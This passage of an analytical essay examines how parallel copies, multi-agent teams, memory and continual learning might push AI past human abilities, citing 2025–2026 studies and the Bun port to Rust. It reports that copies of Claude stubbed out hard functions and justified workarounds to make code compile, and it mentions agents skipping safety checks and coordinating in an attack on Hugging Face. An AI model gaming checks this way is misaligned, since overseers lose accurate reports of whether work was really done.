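More copies can also do a larger job in the same time. Sotala cites John Gustafson's observation that the divisible part of a problem usually grows as people add data, while the rest stays about the same. In ten hours, 50 copies could read 450 hours' worth of documents and have an hour left for planning and writing, which is an advantage if the extra documents matter.

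Amdahl's law ignores the cost of coordination. Lin and colleagues add an efficiency E, so that n copies count as only nE. With E at 0.5, the 50 copies speed up the report by a factor of 7.4 instead of 8.5. But the upper limit is still ten, and adding a copy never makes the work slower, which contradicts Brooks's experience. A formula by Neil Gunther, the universal scalability law, adds a cost for every pair:

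n/(1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1)).

Here α is the share of the work that can't be divided among copies, and β sets the overhead of keeping each pair of copies informed. When β = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. With α = 0.1 and an invented β of 0.001, the speed-up peaks at 6.3 with 30 copies and falls to 4.8 with 100.

### Why a hundred copies can count as three judges

Instead of dividing the work, copies can all answer the same question, such as how much a building will cost, and average their estimates. This helps only as far as their errors differ. Suppose that each of n estimates has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average then has a variance of

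σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

An average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges,

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors of 100 copies have a correlation of 0.3, the copies count as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3, independent judges. Even a million copies would count as no more than 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as about 5.3 independent judges, more than any number of these copies.

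Both correlations are invented, and people who learned from the same textbook can also share its mistakes. But there is good evidence that language models' errors are far from independent. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one large set of test questions, when two different models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model have the same weights, so their errors are probably even more alike, though different instructions and random sampling introduce some variety.

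Shared errors do less harm when an automatic checker can reject wrong answers, because one right answer is then enough. They matter most for forecasts, strategy and other judgements that nobody can check quickly.

### Teams of agents against one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In some teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their results. Others had a leader, discussion among the members, or both. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer. The table shows the percentage change in average score from the single agent to the best and worst team designs.

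| Task | Single agent's score | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Over all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%. The gains in financial analysis came from work that divides easily. A single agent searched the news and then the company's filings, often without examining either in depth. In a team, one agent could examine the filings while others covered regulation and the company's operations, and the leader combined their findings.

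In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the crafting to another, and the inventory to a third, even though every agent could already see it. Their discussion used up steps the team needed for the task.

Coordination overhead relative to a single agent ranged from 58% for teams without discussion to 515% for teams with both a leader and discussion among members. Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on a regression coefficient that doesn't differ significantly from zero. The best teams also still gained a little on office tasks, even though the single agent scored 62.9%.

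The equal number of steps makes this a fair test of organisation, but it leaves out a common reason for using a team, which is to apply more computing to a problem. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers outperformed a single agent by 90% on its internal research test. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra computing.

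In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured how long teams of up to five agents took to complete sets of 20 programming tasks, varying how many of the tasks depended on one another. Under Amdahl's law, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one on the most divisible set and 1.2 times as fast on the least divisible.

The median speed-up over all runs was 1.36 when the experimenters assigned the tasks in advance and 0.88 when the agents chose their own, so a typical team that chose its own tasks was slower than one agent. Agents in these teams overwrote one another's files or began a task before another agent had finished the part it depended on. The median number of failed tests was 19 in these teams and 4 in those with assigned tasks. Fixed assignments had a smaller drawback, which was that an agent that finished early couldn't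 take over work from a slow one.

Token use often increased more than speed. On the least divisible tasks, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

Results for larger teams are less conclusive. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents build web applications, token use per agent is lowest with about eight agents. But splitting a fixed job among more agents naturally reduces each agent's share. The customer pays for total token use, which kept rising as the team grew.

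*AIRA_2* (2026) models the performance of AI research agents as

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1).

Here N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and α, β and γ are constants that depend on the task. Once N is large, going from 10 agents to 20 increases g about as much as going from 20 to 40. The formula helps divide a budget between more agents and more time. It can't reveal a limit on what agents can do in a given time, because it is defined so that P approaches 100 as N grows.

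### The port of Bun

The most impressive example so far of many copies working in parallel is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work, which Sumner supervised in May. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to translate it. The translation took 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, so he has an interest in making the project look successful, but he reports the failures in detail.

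Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude began to interfere with one another. One set aside all the copies' unfinished changes, and another discarded changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the work among four separate copies of the code, with 16 copies of Claude on each.

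At its peak, this arrangement produced about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that the first draft took about two days and fixing the compiler errors (places where the Rust code was invalid) took about 12 hours. The article gives the number of errors as 1,600, while Sumner gives it as 16,000. His figure is more likely to be right, since his log contains 1,610 saved changes for that stage alone.

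During these repairs, the 64 copies formed 16 groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote a fix, two looked for faults in it and one applied the corrections, so only a quarter of the copies were writing fixes. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that the compiler had accepted but that released memory another part of the program still needed. Copies of the same model can evidently catch some of one another's mistakes if they have different information and instructions.

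Parallel copies can also share a bad approach. When told to make the code compile, copies replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, let the agents find errors that both writers and reviewers had missed. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by 14 May the new version passed the tests on all six types of computer that Bun supports. In July Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

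If Sumner's estimate of a year is right, the port was about 33 times as fast as a small team without AI. Nobody tried it with one copy of Claude, so we don't know how much of the speedup came from the number of copies and how much from the speed of each. The job also suited parallel work unusually well, because its thousand-odd files could be translated largely separately, the old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests were ready before the work began. A new program designed from scratch would have had none of these advantages at the start.

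### People as the slow step

The change added more than a million lines of code, too many for anyone to review line by line in the time available. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need more than 2,500 hours, which is over a year of full-time work. Sumner instead monitored the workflows, read their outputs for problems and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

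*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement as the part of a job that cannot be done in parallel, as in Amdahl's law. If people have to make the decisions in a tenth of the work because it is new, agents can make the whole job at most ten times faster. In this model, better agents reduce the human effort each task needs, but the total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the job. The evidence is limited to simulations that follow from the model's own assumptions.

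The port of Bun only partly fits the model. Sumner had to be available for most of the 11 days, but one change to the instructions could correct the same fault in hundreds of files. When work is repetitive, human effort probably grows more slowly than the size of the job. The model's assumption is more plausible in research or product design, where each decision may raise a different problem.

### Whether a collective could outperform a large organisation

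Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could become superintelligent even if no single system exceeded human level. Organisations already solve problems that no individual can, and a human-level system would be much easier to copy than a person. Training a human expert takes two or three decades, while a copy of an expert program only needs a computer to run on.

Genewein and colleagues expect the number of copies to grow quickly. Hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year for the same money, spending on it has grown 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed by a factor of about three each year. Together, these give slightly more than a tenfold increase a year. Ten years at that rate would allow ten billion copies for every one that can run today. This is an extrapolation, and they leave open how long investment can keep growing at that pace. Without that growth, the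 cost of a fixed amount of AI work would still fall by a factor of about a million in a decade.

Communication is another advantage. Large companies have layers of managers because nobody can talk to ten thousand employees. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could come close to doing this, and that copies with the same goals would waste less effort on internal politics. Agents could instead trade in a market, where prices would coordinate them without a leader.

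Each step is plausible, but the evidence comes from much smaller groups. The controlled studies by Kim and Mieczkowski used at most five agents, and the port of Bun used 64. A collective that matched a large organisation would have to coordinate thousands of agents on problems less orderly than porting code. Wide communication may also help less than it seems. If ten thousand agents each sent the chief executive a daily report of 500 tokens, each day's reports would fill a million-token context window five times over. Copies of the chief executive could share the reading, but they would then have to agree with each other.

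Correlated error is a more serious objection. Ten thousand copies can do ten thousand different tasks, but on a question of strategy they may have no more independent opinions than a small committee. Discussion could make this worse. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models are often too agreeable to argue productively, so a confident mistake may spread unchallenged. Using models from several companies should help somewhat, though Elliot Kim's results suggest that their errors also overlap.

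Human organisations also benefit from specialisation, since a chemist and a tax lawyer can do things together that neither could do alone. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because it usually means giving the same general model different instructions. Telling one copy to be a chemist and another to be a lawyer gives them little new knowledge. This weakens the comparison with human organisations, but a collective of copies also has less need to specialise, because every copy already knows some chemistry and some tax law. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies of one model can achieve more together than they would by only working in parallel.

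Copies also have to wait for physical experiments. Suppose a research project takes people ten years, including two years of experiments that have to follow one another. A collective that did all the thinking instantly would still need those two years, so it would finish only five times as fast. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence should be about ten times as fast as a large organisation. To reach that speed, the collective would have to cut the experiments to one year, by choosing them better or replacing some with simulations. Both are possible in principle, but adding more copies would not speed up a physical process such as the growth of a cell culture.

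## Learning that lasts from one task to the next

A new copy of a model has all the original's knowledge, but in ordinary use neither learns from the work it then does. By contrast, an engineer who has spent six months on one program knows which repairs her team tried and abandoned, which test fails even when nothing is wrong, and which customer will complain if a date format changes. A model with fixed weights is the same after its thousandth task on that program as it was before the first, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the scale developed by Hendrycks and colleagues.

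The engineer could write down much of what they have learned. Describing a dead end takes one sentence, and the history of a project takes a few pages. Judgement is harder to write down. An editor who has handled 500 manuscripts can often tell within a page that an argument will fail, but she may not be able to list the signs.

Continual learning means gaining knowledge or skill in use that persists across tasks, without destroying what the system learned before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes one step of it as

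(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ),

where θ stands for the weights, s for anything the system stores outside them, e for its latest experience and U for the procedure that learns from it. A system that keeps notes changes only s. Retraining changes θ between tasks, and some research models change a small set of extra weights while they read.

### Comparing a system with a fresh copy of itself

Rising scores over a series of tasks don't prove that a system is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system on the same tasks twice. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts each task fresh. If r₁ is the average score with experience, r₀ the average score without it and r_max the highest possible score, the gain is

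(r₁ − r₀)/(r_max − r₀).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%.

The tasks have to share something that a system can discover but can't already know. In one of the six task series, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with obscure labels. The agent isn't told that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other goods. It may send up to 15 queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so the agent also has to discard some of what it has learned.

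If learning changes the model's weights, the tester has to make a third check by retesting the skills the model had at the start, including unrelated ones, to measure whether it still has them.

### Notes carried into later tasks

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the handling of notes into three stages. The system first extracts something worth keeping from its work, such as the reason a command failed. It then merges this with its existing notes, removing duplicates and resolving contradictions. In a later task, it finds the relevant notes and places them in the context window. ChatGPT has this kind of memory, which carries preferences from earlier conversations into later ones and updates them as circumstances change, according to Kumari's *AI amnesia* (2026).

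Asawa and colleagues compared several kinds of memory with the simplest alternative, leaving the entire history in the context window. The table gives the gain for two models.

| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its entire history, up to the limit of the window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| One long conversation with compaction (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Memories that the program Mem0 extracts and retrieves | – | 20.2% |
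| A playbook that the system ACE revises after each task | – | 8.6% |
| A notepad that the model edits itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |

Their conclusion that the plain history does better than dedicated memory systems is a little too strong, since Mem0 did just as well with GPT-5.4 and many of the margins of error overlap. But none of the memory systems was clearly better than the plain history, and ACE cost $62.80 a run, more than three times as much as the plain history with the same model.

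Agents usually failed because a note was wrong or outdated. They formed a belief early, often from one or two cases, and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. On a series of epidemiological studies, even the best system learned almost nothing, apparently because chance correlations misled it.

Good notes are useless if the system doesn't read them at the right moment, as with Khan and Lipizzi's agents, which consulted their store only once per trip. Systems can also use notes at the wrong moment. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory for often adding an irrelevant personal detail, such as a remark about the user's job search at the end of an answer about fruit flies.

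*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer models on longer work. It has 120 professional tasks with five levels each. In one task, for an engineer whose team uses an old version of a processor design, the agent lists the repairs made in newer versions, measures a bug, adapts the repairs to the old design, checks its security and then writes a notice for customers, reusing earlier findings as it goes. The agents kept notes and skills (stored instructions for a kind of work) from one task to the next, while their weights stayed fixed.

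The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. It passed 47.7% when it could revise a failed attempt after feedback, and finished all five levels in 28 tasks. These figures look low partly because the scoring is strict. A level has 27 criteria on average, and a system with an independent 97% chance of meeting each one would pass only 44% of such levels. Failing a level also ends the task, so later levels count as failures.

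The grading adds some uncertainty. An AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria. If its errors were spread evenly, it would match people's grades on all 27 criteria for only about 42% of levels.

More importantly, *Continual Learning Exam* did not compare the systems with copies whose memory was reset before each task. The paper acknowledges that this comparison would be necessary to isolate what the systems carried over from earlier tasks. The 47.7% is therefore a good measure of how well an agent does long professional work, but nobody knows how much of it comes from learning.

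### Why new training destroys old skills

Changing a system's weights could in principle give it judgement that can't be written down in a note. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new ruins what the model learned earlier. Researchers described it in small neural networks in 1989.

Even a model with two weights can lose what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. The model is first trained to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Training changes both weights equally and stops at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The model is then trained to output 3 for (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and doesn't change w₂. The model now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but its output for (1, 1) is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

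The model could have learned both facts, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would get both right. Training didn't find these values because it used only the new example. If the old example had stayed in the training data, its error would have pushed w₂ down. This method, called replay, works well, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Other methods penalise changes to weights that matter for old skills, or add new weights and freeze the old ones.

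O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested forgetting in a language model with 4 billion weights. They taught it twenty invented facts one after another, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. Training either repeated each fact in two fixed formats or used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when trained on the fixed formats and 46% when trained on the varied examples. The original model reached 91% when given the relevant fact in its prompt, although the grading was more lenient.

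Repetition also taught models facts that they could reproduce but not apply. If the question is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, the model's answer may include the melting point but not that the vessel would melt. Right after models learned a fact by repetition, their scores were 26 to 28 points higher when answers that gave the fact without the conclusion counted as correct. The difference was only 3 to 4 points when they learned from varied examples.

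In a further experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. It then answered 44 to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly if the later ten came with varied examples, and 8 to 9% if they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference, so forgetting depends mainly on how the later training is done. Forgetting was also incomplete. When training on repeated statements had left the model unable to answer any question about an old fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that the statement of that fact had gained when the model learned it.

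### Retraining on experience

A model can also produce its own training material. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes 2025 work from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which models wrote notes and updated their weights by training on them. One model with a billion weights went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving more than 70%. This shows that a model can benefit from training on its own notes, but not that it can keep many skills over time.

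Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the fact that a model often does much better with an example in its context window. On a test of choosing the right software tool, their model succeeded 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with a suitable one. Their method makes the model its own teacher. For each question x, the student version answers without help, while the teacher version assigns probabilities to the same answer y with an expert's example c in view. Training then reduces the average of

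log π_θ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)

over the student's answers, where π_θ(y | x) is the student's probability for an answer and π(y | x, c) is the teacher's. (A variant that weights the differences by the teacher's probabilities worked best in practice.) Because the student practises on its own answers, training changes it less than copying an expert's wording would.

In one experiment, a single model was trained on tool use, chemistry questions and medical reasoning in turn. When trained with self-distillation, it kept each skill as it learned the next, but with ordinary training on expert answers, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began.

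The method is less reliable than this result suggests. O'Neill and colleagues tried similar forms of self-distillation on their twenty facts, and the model retained 27% or 31%, compared with 46% after ordinary training on varied examples. Results also conflict for a related method, SDPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, when trained on programming problems, SDPO balanced new skill against forgetting better than GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem. But *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO in continual training and sometimes collapsed altogether, as teacher and student reinforced each other's oddities. The first experiment trained on only one new task, which may be why the problem didn't appear there, and lasting learning requires a method that works over many rounds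 of training.

Google researchers have proposed a model that would gather information while in use and stop at intervals to "sleep", according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. While asleep, it would move recent knowledge into newly added weights and practise on examples it had generated. Adding weights protects the old ones, but the model would keep growing with every sleep unless it also removed or merged the added weights.

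### Weights that change while the model reads

The third route gives the model a small set of "fast" weights that change with every piece of text, while the main, "slow" weights stay fixed. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) traces the idea to the 1980s. In one common form, the fast weights W store the link between a cue k and a value v, both lists of numbers, by the rule

W_new = W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ.

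The expression v − Wk is the error in what W currently returns for the cue, and η sets how much of that error to correct. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) takes the value v from the model's internal state after the model has seen the next token, so the model can train on any text it reads.

The two-weight example is a case of this rule, and fast weights forget for the same reason when cues overlap. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) let a model's fast weights adapt to six kinds of text in turn: mathematics, court opinions, philosophy papers, medical papers, technical chat and patents. Each stage made the model better at predicting that kind of text, but later stages often erased the gain.

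The software usually discards fast weights after a single text, so most of this research extends working memory and doesn't provide lasting learning. The updates may also fail to generalise. A change that helps a model predict the next words of a contract may not help it answer a question about the contract an hour later. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) addresses this by including such questions in training, so that the slow weights learn to store what will be useful later.

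### What systems could do by late 2026

Commercial systems relied on the first route. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Claude Cowork and Codex as letting the agent choose what to keep, within fixed procedures for memory and skills. The models' weights changed only when the developer released a new version. Research systems did change their weights, but the experiments above covered twenty facts, three skills and six kinds of text, far less than a person learns in the first month of a new job.

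Companies have practical reasons not to change a model's weights after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, because every safety review, benchmark and integration test applies to one exact set of weights. Mint makes the same point about regulation, which assumes that a model stays the same after its evaluation. Separate weights for every customer would also cost more to run, because the hardware could no longer read the weights once and use them for many customers' conversations.

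### Pooling the experience of many copies

A system that learned as slowly as a person could still gain experience much faster if its copies shared what they learned. At 240 working days a year, ten thousand copies each working eight hours a day would together gain about 42 years of experience every day, as much as a whole human career. Genewein and colleagues count this sharing among the advantages of digital minds. They add that a system could replay or simulate many lifetimes of experience to train one specialist, then run as many copies of it as the work required.

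The simplest form of lasting learning is a shared notebook. If one copy of an AI system discovers that a supplier's catalogue lists the wrong voltage, it can write this down for every other copy to read. According to Pathways AI, 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board during the July attack on Hugging Face, and some came to lead the others because of what they had found out. Copies can evidently spread discoveries quickly, but this single episode doesn't show that any of them would have worked better a month later.

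Copies can also pool full records of their work, and a company can then use them to train the next version. But if an agent skips a safety check because a colleague has already done it, and the record doesn't mention the colleague, a model trained on that record may learn to skip the check.

The most direct form averages the corrections to the weights. Suppose that n copies start with the same weights θ, and that copy i works out from its own experience a correction gᵢ. All of them then move to

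θ_new = θ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n.

Companies already train large models by having many chips work on different batches of text and average their corrections at every step. In 2017 Google announced that it was testing a version of this method on phones, to improve its keyboard without collecting what people typed.

So the arithmetic works for data that engineers have chosen and mixed, but Genewein and colleagues offer no experiment in which copies do different jobs for months and then pool what they have learned. Averaging could blur the details that make experience valuable. If one copy learns that its client writes the day first in dates and another that its client writes the month first, the average suits neither client. A discovery made by only one of n copies also gets only 1/n of the weight, which is a serious drawback if the discovery is rare and important. Copies that kept separate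 notes on each client would avoid both problems, but they would be subject to the failures that notes have.

Pooling experience across copies of a model also requires permission. A law firm might let a model learn from every correction its partners make, as Mint imagines, but would be unlikely to want a rival's copy to use those corrections. Whether pooling would take AI past human limits also depends on which humans it is compared with. Pooled experience would exceed any individual's, but professions already pool theirs through textbooks, case reports and training.

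### Whether anything can stand in for it

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed regard constant learning as the main missing component. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their argument that the world is so much more complex than any model of it that the model has to keep changing. Sutton considers language models about a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The experiments above suggest that a cure is harder than he implies, and the two have an interest in the claim because they have founded a company to build agents that learn constantly.

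The opposing view is that long context windows and frequent retraining can largely replace this kind of learning. Retraining every few months brings a model up to date with published knowledge, and the context window holds the rest. This works less well for private experience that builds up over a long time. A person reading eight hours a day would fill a million-token window in less than seven days, and an agent would fill it much sooner. After that, the system depends on notes or search, which can preserve a record of what failed on a project but probably not the judgement an editor develops through experience.

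The best system in Asawa and colleagues' test used the simplest substitute for lasting learning, which is to keep its whole history in the context window. But it captured only a quarter of the possible improvement, even though it rarely ran short of space on series of a few dozen tasks. The real shortfall may be smaller, because some of the maximum scores may be out of reach for any learner. Giving experts the same series of tasks, with the same feedback and a notebook, would show how much a person can learn from them.

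## Whether more memory, precision and speed amount to deeper thought

A longer context window lets a system read more text, and a proof assistant lets it take more steps without a mistake. Researchers disagree about whether enough of these quantitative increases would let a system think thoughts that people cannot. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* takes three categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence is vastly smarter than people even at the same speed. Faster hardware and copying plainly contribute to the first two, and the dispute is about whether such increases can also produce the third.

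### From quantity to quality

Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn from few observations which actions will best serve one's goals. He starts with human experts, who build detailed mental representations of the situations they meet through practice, so they recognise what to do instead of comparing options. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for such a fire, and he ordered everybody out without knowing why. Then the floor collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he didn't know about.

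In unfamiliar situations, experts imagine how events might unfold. Klein found that these mental simulations rarely have more than three moving parts or six steps. An AI system could in principle track many more, and it could practise on far more cases than anyone sees in a career. Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on people in both simulation and pattern recognition.

Practice helps only when it comes with good feedback. Sotala cites a comparison in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists perform badly. A system may therefore learn very little from ten thousand simulated careers as a stockbroker.

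A forum essay, *Are Human Brains Universal?*, makes the bolder suggestion that a larger working memory could hold abstractions too big for a human brain. For example, 40 species in a lake form 780 pairs, and the right explanation of why the fish are dying might depend on most of those pairs at once. A person who studied the pairs one by one might never see it.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that some useful ideas cannot be broken into smaller ones. People usually deal with complexity by finding a simpler description. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but for most purposes its temperature and pressure are enough to describe it. If the lake has a similar summary, such as the amount of oxygen in the water, a larger memory adds little. The argument also assumes that a system can use all the memory it has, but current models can combine far fewer items than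 fit in their context windows.

If systems with much larger usable memories predicted such lakes no better than an ecologist with a few good concepts and a computer, that would count against the argument. But poor predictions from both could also mean that the lake is unpredictable. If, hypothetically, measurement errors doubled every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead would require measurements 32 times as accurate, and forecasting twenty days further would require them to be 1,024 times as accurate. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but points out that people may be nowhere near them. He is right, but this doesn't establish how much room for improvement there is.

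### The equipment objection

Opponents accept that AI systems will beat people at more and more tasks but deny that this makes the systems more intelligent. They argue that speed, memory and copying let a system perform the same mental operations faster or more often, and that people extend themselves in the same way with notebooks, libraries and computers. Alan Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a clerk with pencil and paper. With enough of both, such a clerk could do any calculation that a computer can.

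*Are Human Brains Universal?* comes close to this view despite its point about larger abstractions. It suggests that human brains may be universal, meaning that they can eventually learn any real-world problem that another mind can learn. This definition is not rigorous, as the paper notes, and it gives civilisation the lifetime of the universe to do the learning. People launch rockets, which chimpanzees never will, but the paper has no example of anything similarly useful that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation never could.

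The claim is hard to apply to anyone alive because the work would take so long. At five seconds a line, a person would need about 24,000 hours, or twelve working years, to read the 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Pencil and paper let people carry out a procedure of any length, but they may not understand it. A person could check every step of the proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

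The objection also implies that people think no more deeply than chimpanzees, which is false. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and consists of much the same kinds of cells. If an improvement counts as mere equipment whenever the basic operations stay the same, then the human advantage over chimpanzees is mere equipment too.

Some defenders add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner, and that a result nobody could ever explain would not be intelligent. The second claim makes the objection true by definition, because it excludes the one case that could refute it. A fairer version would predict that experts with the same tools and plenty of time can at least follow whatever an AI system discovers. If experts repeatedly failed to follow results that demonstrably work, that would count against the objection.

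### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues attribute the hypothesis of an abstraction barrier to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect physical reality with symbols. Current models learn from text in which people have already made that connection.

Their example is a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reach general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, high scores on today's tests reflect mastery of existing human knowledge and are a poor guide to whether AI can go beyond it.

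The example seems convincing partly because it sets such a high human standard. No individual got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein finished his in 1915. Between those dates, thousands of people built instruments, ran experiments and developed new mathematics. A fair test would give the model the same opportunities.

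General relativity is still a good example, because it did not come from a mass of data. The main unexplained observation was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree. More memory and faster reading would not have added much to that evidence. But Einstein took the mathematics of curved space from Bernhard Riemann, so even this discovery depended on recombining existing ideas.

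Lerchner claims that training on human text does not produce new basic concepts, and that only an experiencing agent can produce them. Experiments can test the first claim. The second is weaker because no test of behaviour can settle it. If a system introduced a useful new concept, a defender of the claim could always say that it became a concept only when a person understood it.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) tries to make a similar limit precise. It defines the support of the training data as the set of pairs that occur in it with non-zero probability,

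Ω = {(x, y) : P(x, y) > 0},

where x is an input, y an output and P the distribution of the training data. It holds that a model's knowledge is strictly confined to a boundary that its training data set. The definition of Ω does not establish this on its own, because a finite set of examples leaves out nearly everything, including most sums of two ten-digit numbers. A model that has learned to add gets many of those right. What matters is how far a model can generalise from its examples, which is a question for experiments. A system that can run an experiment and read the result also gets information that was never in its training data.

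Even if the barrier exists, Genewein and colleagues think it may not limit large groups of copies. They also think reinforcement learning in the physical world might overcome it, though progress would then depend on how fast experiments can be run.

### Lawrence's narrow channel

Neil Lawrence's argument that people form abstractions because they can say so much less than they think uses a ratio he calls the embodiment factor,

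internal processing capacity / rate of input and output.

According to Genewein and colleagues, the ratio is high for people and low for machines.

A thousand observations of a planet, with two coordinates each, make 2,000 numbers, but six numbers are enough to describe its orbit around the Sun. An astronomer who can pass on only a few lines has a stronger reason to look for the orbit than a computer that can send all 2,000 numbers.

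A 2008 experiment with people supports part of this. Simon Kirby and colleagues in Edinburgh taught volunteers random words for 27 combinations of shape, colour and movement. Each learner saw only about half the words but had to name every combination, and the next learner studied those answers. When the experimenters removed duplicate words before passing the answers on, the words developed separate parts for shape, colour and movement within ten learners. Learners could then name combinations they had never seen.

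The weakest step in Lawrence's argument is the assumption that a machine with a wide channel has no other reason to compress. Language models have another reason, because their weights can hold only a tiny fraction of their training text. The argument therefore applies better to a computer that stores everything than to a trained model. It would gain support if models with more storage relied on shallower concepts than models with less storage but the same training data and test scores.

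### Chess concepts that AlphaZero found

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so its concepts did not come from human players. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that people lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, a direction in the network's internal activity. For each chess position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rejected. If z⁺ is the network's activity at some point in the chosen line and z⁻ its activity at the same point in a rejected line, they looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

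v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

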